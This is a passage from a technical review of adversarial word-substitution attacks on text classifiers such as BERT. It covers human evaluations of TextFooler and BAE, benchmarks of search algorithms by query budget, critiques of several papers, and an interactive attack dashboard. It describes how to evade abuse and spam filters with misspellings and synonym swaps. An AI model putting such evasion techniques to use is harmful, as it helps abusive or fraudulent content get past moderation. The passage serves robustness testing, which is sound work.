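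Each participant saw nine altered texts, one from each attack. They read five of these one at a time, mixed with five original texts, and labelled each text as positive or negative and judged whether a computer had altered it. For the other four, they first tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were, and then compared each text with its original.

Participants gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of the damage done by the alterations than the 28% of altered reviews that did not get the original label, because participants also disagreed with the original labels of some unaltered reviews.

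The attacks differed widely in how often they kept the label. BAE and CLARE, a similar attack, kept it in only 55.4% of cases, only slightly better than chance. TextFooler kept it in 85.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts. Three other attacks, including a faster version of the genetic attack, did about as well as TextFooler.

This seems to conflict with TextFooler's rating of 3.28 in the earlier study, but Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked how well meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved). TextFooler scored 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". Readers could usually still tell that a negative review was negative, even though it no longer said quite the same thing. For a sentiment classifier, a constraint on the whole meaning is therefore stricter than the definition of an adversarial example requires.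 Some of the successes that TFAdjusted excluded may have been genuine, though this argument does little to support BAE.

The participants were less forgiving about style. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of the changed words. Clarity mattered most, with participants suspecting 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated as unclear but only 25.5% of those they rated as very clear.

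The study also casts doubt on automatic grammar checks. Participants reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues had preferred software to people for checking grammar because grammar follows rules. If the software misses this much, TFAdjusted's 0% means only that it added no errors of the kinds LanguageTool detects.

Another grammar result needs caution. Dyrmishi and colleagues report, to their surprise, that people noticed errors more often in texts they took to be human-written. But the questionnaire asked whether a text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" answers as reports of errors, participants in fact suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, as one would expect.

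### How suspicious the texts look

Some alterations look more suspicious than others; a bizarre synonym, for example, looks more suspicious than a typo. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Mechanical Turk workers rated 603 Rotten Tomatoes reviews and four altered versions of each, for a total of 3,015 texts. Most texts received one rating, and 315 received three.

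The originals averaged 2.05. The genetic attack averaged 2.23 and TextFooler 2.24, and neither showed a statistically significant difference from the originals. A character-level attack that makes typos averaged 2.55 and BAE 2.68. Every average was below 3, on the "human" side of the scale.

These results look much milder than the earlier ones. The table compares the three studies on TextFooler and counts a score of 4 or 5 on the graded scale as suspicion.

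| | Morris and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tonni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of originals among the texts shown | Half | Half | One in five |
| Suspected TextFooler texts | 57% | 61.5% | 21% |
| Suspected originals | 18.6% | 21.4% | 17% |

Tonni and colleagues suggest counting every score above 1 as suspicion. Across all four attacks, this would count 71% of altered texts as suspicious, which is closer to the 60% in the 2023 study. But it would also count 61% of the originals as suspicious, far more than the 21% in that study, so it doesn't reconcile the two studies' results.

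The choice of texts may explain part of the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately covered a wide range of edit sizes. In the survey's questions about suspicion, about a third of the TextFooler texts had 35% to 40% of their words replaced, compared with an average of 18.9% in the Rotten Tomatoes test described above. They found that suspicion rises with the share of changed words, so their suspicion figure is probably too high for typical TextFooler output. The choice of texts should affect their figures for preserved labels less, because they found no link between the number of changes and whether readers kept the label.

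Ratings of suspicion are also noisy. Tonni and colleagues calculated disagreement on a text as the average distance of its three ratings from their median. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 5 have a median of 2 and distances of 1, 0 and 3, so the disagreement is 4/3 ≈ 1.33, the maximum for three raters on this scale. Disagreement averaged 0.61, and all three raters agreed on only 43 of the 315 texts. Three colleagues of the researchers, all native speakers, disagreed about as much on a smaller sample, so carelessness among the online workers is probably not the cause.

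Existing similarity measures can't replace these suspicion ratings. Tonni and colleagues compared the ratings with several standard measures of how close an altered text is to its original, and found correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. A tester who wants to measure how suspicious altered texts look has to ask people or train a model on their answers.

The researchers tried the second option by adding their best model, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with human ratings, to TextFooler as an extra constraint with a maximum score of 2.5. They then tested the new versions of 23 texts that the model had rated as particularly suspicious. When five raters had to choose which version was human-written, a majority picked the new one for 18 of the 23 texts. This shows that a search can optimise for texts that look less suspicious, but 23 hand-picked texts are too few to say how well it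 works in general.

### Whether edits need to go unnoticed

Some attackers may not need to make their edits inconspicuous. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that somebody who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and have the abuse understood. A reader who notices odd spelling will still understand the insult. In their view, an attack in a security setting should prioritise fooling the detector, keeping the harmful content and using few queries over small edits and fluent text.

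Their example is an offensive post. The synonym attack PWWS changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer", which made the post almost incomprehensible. Their imitation of a real user put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. These edits are obvious, but they preserve the offensive content much better.

Chen and colleagues built such tricks into an attack called ROCKET, which needs only the classifier's labels. It adds distracting words, then inserts spaces or stray characters and deletes, swaps or substitutes letters until the label changes. On hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 10.4% and 78.5 queries for TextFooler. DeepWordBug, at a strong setting, succeeded 85.4% of the time. Against a classifier trained on the SpamAssassin emails, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of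 the time, and no attack exceeded 2.2%.

The argument is weaker when the attacker needs the reader's trust. Tonni and colleagues point to phishing emails, which standard security advice tells people to spot by looking for errors and other signs of poor writing. Readers will also ignore a fake review if they can see that a computer has garbled it. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a fake news story that evades a detector by renaming a well-known person "Donald Hobo", which would fool few readers. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they look natural, and would give up naturalness only where it conflicts with the attacker's main goals.

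The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that an edit go unnoticed, but they still require the text to carry the harmful content. If an edit removes the abuse from a post, a filter is right to let the post through, however the edit looks. A tester can therefore leave out non-suspicion, grammaticality and overlap when the threat model allows it, but the edit must always preserve the correct label. For an abuse filter, this means asking readers whether the edited post is still abusive, rather than whether it looks normal or means exactly what it did before.

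## Comparing search algorithms in the same search space and query budget

When Morris and colleagues ran two searches under the same constraints, the gap between them shrank to a few percentage points. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) extended this test to a range of search algorithms, search spaces and query budgets. They complained that researchers who propose a new search usually change the search space too. In an extreme case, a 2019 paper claimed to beat the genetic attack with a search that had no constraint on meaning.

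### Three search spaces

The researchers attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers on three datasets: long Yelp reviews, the short Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (often called MR), and SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. They report results for BERT on all three datasets and for the LSTM on Yelp and MR. With three search spaces for each of these five combinations, there are 15 settings.

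| Search space | Source of substitutes | Similarity constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Nearest words in the adjusted map of meanings that TextFooler uses | Word similarity and BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| WordNet | Synonyms listed in WordNet | Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.9 |
| HowNet | Words that share basic units of meaning in the HowNet database | BERTScore of at least 0.9 |

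BERTScore compares two texts by matching the vectors that BERT computes for their words. All three search spaces also protect stopwords, allow only one change per word, and require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word.

Yoo and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.9 because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds preserve meaning better. This threshold is stricter for angular similarity than for cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.9 between word vectors allows an angle of about 26°, while an angular similarity of 0.9 between sentence vectors allows 18°. The HowNet space has no word-level similarity check and was by far the easiest to attack in.

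Giving the algorithms the same search space also required code changes. The published genetic and particle swarm searches could combine two texts that met the constraints into one that broke them. Yoo and colleagues added a constraint check after each combination to keep these searches in the same space as the others.

### How the searches work

Let W be the number of words in a text and T the number of substitutes per word. Every search in the benchmark ranks variants by 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct label.

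Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the highest-scoring text, and repeats from there until the label changes or no swaps remain. For a text with W words and up to T substitutes per word, it may need up to W rounds of up to W × T queries, so the worst-case number of queries grows with W²T.

Beam search works the same way but keeps the best b texts after each round instead of one. It can therefore recover when a promising first swap doesn't lead to a successful attack, but it uses up to b times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues tested values of 4 and 8 for b.

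Word importance ranking, the method behind TextFooler, BAE and DeepWordBug, goes through the words only once, so its cost grows with WT. The benchmark includes five ways to choose the order:

- Masking replaces each word in turn with a token for an unknown word and measures how much the score changes.
- Deletion removes each word instead.
- The PWWS ranking multiplies the change from masking by the largest gain that any substitute for that word achieves, so it has to try all the substitutes before it makes its first swap.
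- The gradient ranking calculates each word's influence from the model's parameters, which requires white-box access.
- Random order serves as a control.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. In each generation, it keeps the highest-scoring text and replaces the others with "children". Each child has two parents, and higher-scoring texts are more likely to be chosen as parents. The algorithm takes each of the child's words from one parent or the other at random, then picks one word and swaps in the substitute that scores best. The search ends after 20 generations if nothing has fooled the classifier. With p texts, g generations and up to T substitutes per word, the number of queries grows with gpT and doesn't depend on the length of the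 text.

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that tracks the best variant of each text so far and the best variant in the whole swarm. In each round, a text may copy words from its own best variant and then from the swarm's. During the search, the probability of moving towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the texts spread out early and converge late. A random swap then keeps the search from settling too soon. Yoo and colleagues' implementation scores all the possible swaps before drawing one, which raises the query count to gpWT.

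The table shows the effect of text length, assuming 4 substitutes per word and a search that never succeeds. The figures for the genetic and swarm searches follow directly from gpT and gpWT.

| Search | Maximum queries, 10 words | Maximum queries, 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by masking | 50 | 500 |
| Greedy | 220 | 20,200 |
| Beam, width 8 | 1,480 | 158,800 |
| Genetic | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Particle swarm | 48,000 | 480,000 |

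Greedy search uses far fewer queries than the genetic algorithm on the short text but far more on the long one. Real runs use far fewer queries than these maximums because most successful attacks need only a few swaps.

### Results on Yelp

The table gives the attack success rate against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search | GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
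| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% (187) | 55.3% (232) | 92.3% (344) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
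| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Greedy search succeeds on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of texts depending on the search space, a range of almost 54 points. In GloVe, the strictest space, the success rates of all the methods are between 29.9% and 47.2%. If one paper tested greedy search in the HowNet space and another tested particle swarm in the GloVe space, greedy search would seem twice as effective, even though particle swarm beats it in all three spaces.

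The higher success rates also require many more queries. In the GloVe space, particle swarm's success rate is 14 percentage points higher than that of ranking by masking, but it uses 108 times as many queries per success.

HowNet's high success rates are probably due in large part to the number of substitutes it offers. Zang and colleagues counted an average of 13.9 per word on IMDB reviews, compared with 3.6 from WordNet. For "pie", HowNet suggests "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn", among dozens of others. These are poor synonyms, even if they rarely change the sentiment of a review. When Zang and colleagues used HowNet with their swarm search to attack BERT, readers gave the original label to 72% of altered film-review sentences, compared with 90% of unaltered ones. So some of the successful attacks in this search space are not genuine, whichever search algorithm finds them, because they change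 the sentiment of the text.

Ranking words by importance produces lower-quality adversarial examples than beam search because it changes more of the text. On texts where every method fooled the classifier in the GloVe space, beam search with a width of 8 changed 3.2% of the words, ranking by masking 6.5% and particle swarm 6.6%. Ranking fixes the order of edits in advance, so some of them change words that turn out not to matter, while beam search looks for the most effective swap at each step.

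These results also explain why the genetic algorithm once looked strong. Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97% success rate on IMDB, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline, but that baseline picked the words to change at random. On Yelp, in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the genetic algorithm still beat random order in all three search spaces, but ordinary greedy search beat the genetic algorithm in all three with between a sixth and a third of the queries. Across the 15 settings, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than the wider beam search in only one, and it used more queries in 11.

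Zang and colleagues compared three search algorithms using the same source of substitutes, and their particle swarm search had the highest attack success rate every time. Against BERT on film-review sentences, with WordNet synonyms, it succeeded 80.9% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the genetic algorithm and 64.6% for a PWWS-style greedy search. However, the table's six figures for the genetic algorithm with HowNet are identical to those for particle swarm with word embeddings, which looks like a copying error. They also ran the genetic and particle swarm searches for equal numbers of iterations, but an iteration can use a different number of queries in each. In Yoo and colleagues' implementation, one iteration of particle swarm can take W times as many queries as one generation of the genetic algorithm, where W is the number of words in the input.

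### When the choice of search matters

The choice of search algorithm makes little difference on short texts in a strict search space, because the algorithms have few options to choose from. Against BERT on MR, success rates in the GloVe space range from 17.0% to 21.8%, a difference of about 24 reviews in 500. In the HowNet space, which offers more options, success rates on the same reviews range from 48.8% for random order to 82.4% for particle swarm, and greedy search beats ranking by masking by 25 percentage points.

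Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted those options. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, the average word in the map of meanings has only 0.72 neighbours, and words that have any neighbours average 2.63. The sentence and part-of-speech constraints then remove some of these. An attack that picks positions and substitutes at random, without comparing alternatives, succeeded on 11.5% of MR reviews with about 5 queries each. Greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35. When Berger and colleagues let the random attack keep sampling, it reached 17.3% with 15 queries. (This version could change the same word repeatedly, so it had a slightly larger search space than its rivals.)

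Removing the constraints made the task too easy. Nearly every search reached about 100% attack success, including the random attack with repeated sampling, which needed only 16 queries on average. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is unsuitable for research on search methods because its constraints are too strict and its victim classifiers are too easy to fool.

The first half of that conclusion is hard to accept. Loosening the constraints to give clever searches more room would bring back the false successes that human readers exposed. It would be better to find more substitutes that readers accept, or to use longer texts, where even a few options per word leave a large search space. On Yelp, the methods already differ by 17 points in the strictest space. Random sampling also works much less well on long reviews. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *BufferSearch* that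 it left BERT with 62.8% accuracy on IMDB, while their own attack left it with 11.7%.

### What an average query count leaves out

Yoo and colleagues average query counts over successful attacks only. A failed attack usually takes more queries than a successful one, because it continues until the search runs out of options. Ranking by masking fails on two-thirds of the Yelp texts in the GloVe space, and its average of 187 queries excludes those failures. An attacker with 1,000 messages to send uses queries on all of them, including those where the attack fails.

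Averaging query counts over successful attacks only also penalises a search that succeeds on difficult texts. Suppose search A succeeds on 30 texts with 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Search B succeeds on the same 30 texts with 100 queries each, and on another 10 with 1,000 each. B's average is (30 × 100 + 10 × 1,000) / 40 = 325 queries, more than three times A's, although B needed the same number of queries as A on the texts where both succeeded.

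*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) reports the average number of queries over every attacked text and over only the texts that both its own attack and PWWS fooled. The first average measures the attacker's overall query use, and the second compares how quickly the two attacks succeed on the same texts.

Query counts can also differ between papers that describe the same setting. For the genetic algorithm against BERT on MR in the GloVe space, Yoo and colleagues report 516 queries and Berger and colleagues report 2,659. Both report 35 queries for greedy search, so the difference probably comes from the version or settings of the genetic algorithm.

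### Success at each query budget

A curve of success against budget contains more information than any average. Let qᵢ be the number of queries a search has used when it first fools text i, or infinity if it never does. The success rate at budget q is then

S(q) = (number of attacked texts with qᵢ ≤ q) / (number of attacked texts).

The attack success rate at each query budget includes failed attacks in the denominator, so a search algorithm can't appear more efficient by stopping early on difficult texts. A tester can plot the whole curve of success rate against budget from one run with a high query limit, provided that the search doesn't adjust its behaviour to the limit.

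Yoo and colleagues plotted these curves up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI, and the order of the methods changes with the budget. With very few queries, random order and the gradient ranking lead because they start swapping words immediately. Masking and deletion must first use one query per word to rank the words, so on a 100-word review they have made no swaps after 100 queries. Masking and deletion soon overtake random order, which shows that the ranking is worth the queries it uses. Greedy and beam search pass them at larger budgets. The genetic and swarm searches trail for most of the range, and particle swarm needs a very large budget to reach its higher final success rate.

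SNLI is different because its sentences are short. Against BERT in the GloVe space, greedy search needs an average of 7 queries per success and ranking by masking needs 22. When most words have no valid substitute, trying every swap takes fewer queries than ranking every word.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word importance ranking for longer texts or when time is short. For long texts with no limit on queries, they recommend beam search or particle swarm. A robustness test should use the query budget in its threat model. If a spam filter blocks a sender after 200 attempts, the success rate at 20,000 queries is a poor measure of the danger from that sender.

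At low query budgets, results partly reflect the settings of the search. With 4 substitutes per word, a genetic algorithm with a population of 60 texts uses about 240 queries to build the first one. A smaller population might do better with 500 queries and worse with 5,000. A test of what a genetic algorithm can do with 500 queries should therefore use settings tuned for that budget.

Other studies have found similar curves. *TextHacker* (2022) tested attacks that use only the model's predicted labels, with BERT as the target and IMDB reviews as the data. Genetic and swarm searches did poorly up to 2,000 queries, then improved rapidly but did not catch up with the paper's own attack. Lv and colleagues tested budgets of 30 to 750 queries on MR and 100 to 2,500 on Yelp and IMDB. Their attack did several times better than TextFooler and PWWS at the smallest budgets, but the gap shrank as the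 budget grew, and results from the largest budget alone would have shown almost no difference.

Some attacks need fewer queries per text because they use prior knowledge that the query count doesn't reflect. Lv and colleagues' attack records how much each swap lowered the classifier's score on earlier texts, and by default tries only about the best 30% of the substitutes it has on record. On MR, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.5% using 86 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 9.5% using 145. This suits a spammer with thousands of messages, but an attacker with a single message has no record to use.

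Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, rank words partly with a separate model trained on a different dataset. They also group similar variants and query only one from each group. They report that this takes 75% fewer queries than earlier attacks and lowers the success rate by less than 2%. In response to Yoo and colleagues' criticism, they compared their search with each of four others in that method's own search space, so the saving comes from the search. However, the attacker needs suitable data and a second model.

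### GAversary

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced a genetic attack called GAversary. It picks a word at random, looks at up to four words on either side, uses the map of meanings to find words that fit the gap, and keeps the candidate that moves the classifier furthest towards an error. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and with A2T, a synonym attack that ranks words by gradient. The table shows their results against BERT.

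| | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR: accuracy under attack (84.2% before) | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| MR: words changed | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| MR: queries | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| AG News: accuracy under attack (95.1% before) | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| AG News: words changed | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| AG News: queries | 123 | 27 | 218 |

GAversary fooled BERT on about 77% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly, while BAE fooled it on about 57%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the test sets contain about 1,000 film reviews and 7,600 news articles. The pattern also holds for the two older types of neural network in the study.

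GAversary's 20-point lead over BAE doesn't show that its genetic search is better than BAE's greedy one, because the two attacks also use different search spaces. They take their substitutes from different sources, and only BAE constrains part of speech and similarity. Yoo and colleagues' greedy search gained 54 points on Yelp when only the search space changed, so GAversary's lead could easily come from its looser constraints. Singh and colleagues could test this by running each search with the other attack's transformation and constraints, which would take little extra work because they built GAversary in TextAttack.

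The average similarity to the original is almost the same for all three attacks on MR (0.84 to 0.87), but sentence encoders are a weak check on similarity, and no readers labelled the altered texts. Some of the printed examples are good, such as "ultimate frontier" for "final frontier", but others are poor. GAversary changed "over the screen" to "over per screen". The paper lists "the" among the stopwords that the attack leaves alone, so either this protection failed or the description is wrong.

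The query counts also need careful reading. A2T's low counts depend on its gradient ranking, which a black-box attacker could not use. The paper also reports GAversary's settings inconsistently. Its text gives a population of 60 and a maximum of 20 generations, which allows twice as many candidate texts as the population of 20 and 30 generations in its settings table. Even a population of 20 would take 100 swaps to set up, at five per text, and the attack queries the classifier to choose each swap. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 92 queries against one of the older networks on MR, unless the count leaves out many repeated queries. Using the released code to plot success rate against query budget would show how GAversary compares with BAE at 63 queries, BAE's average.

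### A 93.75% success rate on a classifier that was guessing

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, ran TextFooler against BERT on 100 film-review sentences from SST-2, a two-category sentiment dataset. They presented the study at the RANLP conference in September 2025. BERT classified 48 sentences correctly, and TextFooler changed its label on 45 of them. The attack success rate is therefore

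(48 − 3) / 48 = 93.75%,

and accuracy under attack is 3%. The arithmetic is right for the definition used in the results. The paper also gives another formula for the success rate, which divides by all the test texts and would make it 45%.

The 48% accuracy is a problem because guessing at random between two categories gives 50%, and Zang and colleagues' BERT was 90.3% accurate on the same dataset. The model that Gidatkar and colleagues attacked had probably not learned the task, or the test had mismatched its outputs with the labels. If the model was guessing, its 48 correct answers were luck, and its scores may have been so close to 50% that almost any edit would change the label. The result shows that TextFooler can change this model's output, but it provides very little evidence about a BERT classifier that works.

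The small sample adds uncertainty, since 45 successes out of 48 are compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 98%. The victim classifier's accuracy matters more, because a test on a broken classifier is flawed however many texts it uses.

The study's other main finding is that two models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, resisted every attack. The RoBERTa result is based on only seven texts, because the model misclassified the other 13 of the 20 test texts before any attack. Even an attack that succeeds on 35% of texts would fail on all seven about one time in twenty. The summary table also lists RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack as 20%, but the detailed table lists it as 35%.

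The models were not tested in the same way either. RoBERTa was attacked only with BERTAttack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, and Flan-T5 only with TextFooler. According to the paper's description of the set-up, RoBERTa was tested on question answering and BERT on sentiment classification. The ranking of the three models therefore reflects differences in attack and task as well as in model.

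The 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa measure the attacker's work. Gidatkar and colleagues interpret them as the computation an effective defence requires, but RoBERTa had no added defence and made only one ordinary prediction per query. The count is high because every attack failed and ran until it had no options left. An average over successful attacks alone would have excluded these queries.

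## Interactive tools for configuring and inspecting attacks

Reading attacked texts on screen helps a tester notice absurd word swaps and repeated changes to words that make no difference, which an average over a thousand texts doesn't show. Several research groups have therefore built tools that let a person set up an attack, watch it run and correct its edits. Some also colour the words that matter most to the classifier, though this highlighting is a different and less reliable kind of help.

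### The Ontario Tech dashboard

In *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation*, Laughlin, Collins and colleagues (2019) describe a browser dashboard they built at Ontario Tech University. They observe that people struggle to invent adversarial examples but are good at picking the best wording from several options, while algorithms have the opposite strengths. So the dashboard first runs an automatic attack, then helps the user repair the result. It works with any classifier that returns a numerical score.

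The user begins by deciding what the altered text has to preserve. Laughlin and colleagues list six properties. Meaning, syntax and low suspicion largely match the semantics, grammaticality and non-suspicion constraints of Morris and colleagues. The others are:

- Content: a text about a particular person or company is still about them.
- Legibility: a person can make out the characters, unlike in a heavily distorted captcha.
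- Readability: a person can follow the text easily, without a string of rare words.

The six properties guide the choice of attack but are not settings in the software. Laughlin and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree. Their demonstration requires low suspicion, so they use word swaps instead of misspellings and leave the user to fix the damage to meaning and syntax.

The actual settings are numerical. The user chooses the number of generations, the number of texts in each generation, how many substitutes to consider per word, and how far a substitute may lie from the original word in a map of word meanings. The attack on a text ends at the last generation or earlier, if it meets one of four stopping conditions:

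- The classifier's score passes a threshold, such as the line between negative and positive.
- The word mover's distance reaches a limit. This is the smallest total distance that the words of one text would have to travel through the map of meanings to become the words of the other.
- The attack has used up its time.
- The score is improving too slowly from one generation to the next.

The time limit is a poor choice for a test that others need to repeat, because a faster computer can run more queries in the same time. The last condition can end a search just before a combination of swaps would have worked, so testers who use it should report it as part of the attack budget.

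### From "disappointment" to "surprise"

The attack is a version of the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues. It is more likely to pick a word to swap if the word has many neighbours in the map. After every generation, the dashboard displays the best text so far.

Laughlin and colleagues replace the adjusted word embedding that Alzantot and colleagues used with an unadjusted one, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Antonyms can therefore be neighbours, so Laughlin and colleagues filter them out with WordNet, but this doesn't remove words that differ in meaning without being opposites.

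In one example, the attack made the classifier label a short, very negative film review as positive by swapping six words. Four of the swaps were "definitely" to "certainly", "awful" to "abysmal", "very" to "pretty" and "big" to "huge". The other two were worse. The opening "This is not a very good movie" became "Clearly is not a very good movie", and "a big disappointment" became "a huge surprise". An antonym filter wouldn't block the swap of "disappointment" for "surprise", since the two words aren't opposites.

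To find edits like these, the user can colour the words of the altered review in three ways:

| Colouring | What the dashboard calculates | What stands out in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the score | The change in the classifier's score when the word's nearest neighbour replaces it | "Clearly" and "certainly" are bold, "acting" and "story" faint |
| Chance of selection | The number of neighbours within the distance limit | "very" has many, "acting" very few |
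| Fit in context | How probable a language model finds the word in that position | "abysmal" is among the worst fits |

The influence colouring measures how useful swapping a word would be to the attacker, which can differ from how much the classifier relies on that word. If "bad" is the main reason for a negative prediction, replacing it with its neighbour "terrible" will probably change little, so "bad" will look unimportant.

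The fit-in-context colouring has a different weakness. The language model isn't given the original review, so it can show that a word is odd in its sentence but not that the meaning has changed. It gives "abysmal" a low probability because the word is rare, even though it is a good synonym for "awful". "A huge surprise" is ordinary English, and Laughlin and colleagues say that the user notices it, not that the colouring flagged it.

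Clicking a word opens a scatterplot of possible replacements. Words further to the right are more similar to the current word, words higher up fit the context better, and brighter words move the classifier's score further towards the wrong label. The best candidates are bright words in the top right corner. For "awful", the plot shows "terrible" and "horrible", which are good substitutes but weaken the attack. It shows no good candidate for "disappointment", so the user may have to type one in. The software then locks every word the user has edited so that restarting the attack doesn't change it.

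An event log records each generation and each manual edit, with the time, the number of swaps, the word mover's distance and the classifier's score. Clicking an entry restores that version of the text, so users can easily try an edit and go back. The log also shows how much of the final text came from the algorithm and how much from the person.

In the demonstration, the repairs pushed the score back below the threshold, so the corrected review no longer fooled the classifier. The user then looked for further swaps and found that "movie" had many neighbours and a strong influence on the score. Laughlin and colleagues don't report how often repairs undo an attack, which anyone using the dashboard to measure robustness would want to know. If most attacks stop working once a person has fixed the wording, their original successes came largely from bad edits.

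The dashboard also ranks attacked texts to help the user decide which to repair first. It multiplies the share of original words that remain, the average language model score of the swapped words, and the lowest of those scores, then lists the texts from the lowest result to the highest. A text that keeps 66% of its words, with an average score of 29% and a minimum of 7%, gets 0.66 × 0.29 × 0.07 ≈ 0.013 and appears at the top. The language model scores measure how well the swapped words fit their context, and none of the three factors measures meaning, so a review whose only bad edit was "surprise" could appear near the bottom.

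### Debugging the attack and comparing classifiers

The dashboard also exposes mistakes in the attack's configuration. In one example, the chance-of-selection colouring immediately shows the user that the attack is very likely to change the word "It", although "it" is on the list of protected words. The list is case-sensitive, so the capitalised word at the start of a sentence isn't protected. A mistake like this would be very hard to notice in a table of success rates.

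Laughlin and colleagues then ran the attack for 10 generations against three sentiment classifiers on IMDB reviews. On unaltered reviews, VADER, which adds up scores from a hand-made word list, was 59% accurate. An LSTM was 84% accurate, and ULMFiT, a neural network pretrained on general text, was 95.4% accurate. The attack changed about 5% of the words for VADER, with an average word mover's distance of 0.091, and over 20% for ULMFiT, with an average distance of 0.289. The researchers conclude that ULMFiT is the most robust of the three.

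That may be right, but the amount of change is weak evidence for it. Few swaps could mean that the classifier was easy to fool, or that the search found few useful swaps and left the text almost unchanged. The paper also charts the average change in score, which doesn't show how many reviews changed label. VADER's 59% accuracy is close to guessing on a dataset split evenly between positive and negative reviews, so its figures share some of the problem with the 48% BERT model in the previous section. Accuracy under attack would have been a better comparison.

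The displays themselves use queries. Scoring every word of the 45-word film review takes up to 45 queries, and a scatterplot with 20 candidates takes another 20. The dashboard scores the whole text again after each swap, because one change can alter the effect of all the others. Six manual repairs would therefore take up to 390 queries. Developers testing their own classifier can run that many, but an attacker blocked by a spam filter after 200 attempts cannot. Laughlin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unlimited access.

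The dashboard's developers had not tested it with users. They planned to have online workers rate the quality of attacked texts with and without human repairs. The film review is their own demonstration, so it shows what the tool can do when its developers use it.

### Trading attack efficiency against text quality

Laughlin's (2021) doctoral thesis, *A mixed-method approach to analyze the robustness of natural language processing classifiers*, extended this work. According to its abstract, it added a threat-modelling system that applies a set of constraints to the attack, which the user can customise. In the dashboard, the six properties only guided the choice of attack. The thesis measures an attack's efficiency by its success rate and the computation it requires, and measures text quality by asking people how manipulated the texts seem. It then uses a set of equations to find the best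 compromise between efficiency and quality. Laughlin also used the method to evaluate adversarial training, and built a document viewer for exploring the search space and the importance of each word.

Stricter constraints improve the text but lower the success rate, as TFAdjusted showed, which makes combining the two measures attractive. Any equation that does this has to set how much each measure counts, and that choice can decide which attack scores higher. An example is a simple weighted average (not one of the thesis's equations) of the Rotten Tomatoes results of Morris and colleagues. TextFooler had a success rate of 86.6% and an average meaning rating of 3.37 out of 5, while TFAdjusted had 10.6% and 4.18. Rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the ratings are about 0.59 and 0.80. With equal weights, TextFooler scores 0.73 and TFAdjusted 0.45. With 90% of the weight on quality,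 TextFooler scores 0.62 and TFAdjusted 0.73. They tie when quality has about 79% of the weight.

The correct weight depends on the threat model and can't be determined from the data alone. A tester who reports only the combined score hides the choice of weight. It is usually clearer to fix a minimum quality first and then compare success rates among attacks that meet it.

### People working with an attack algorithm

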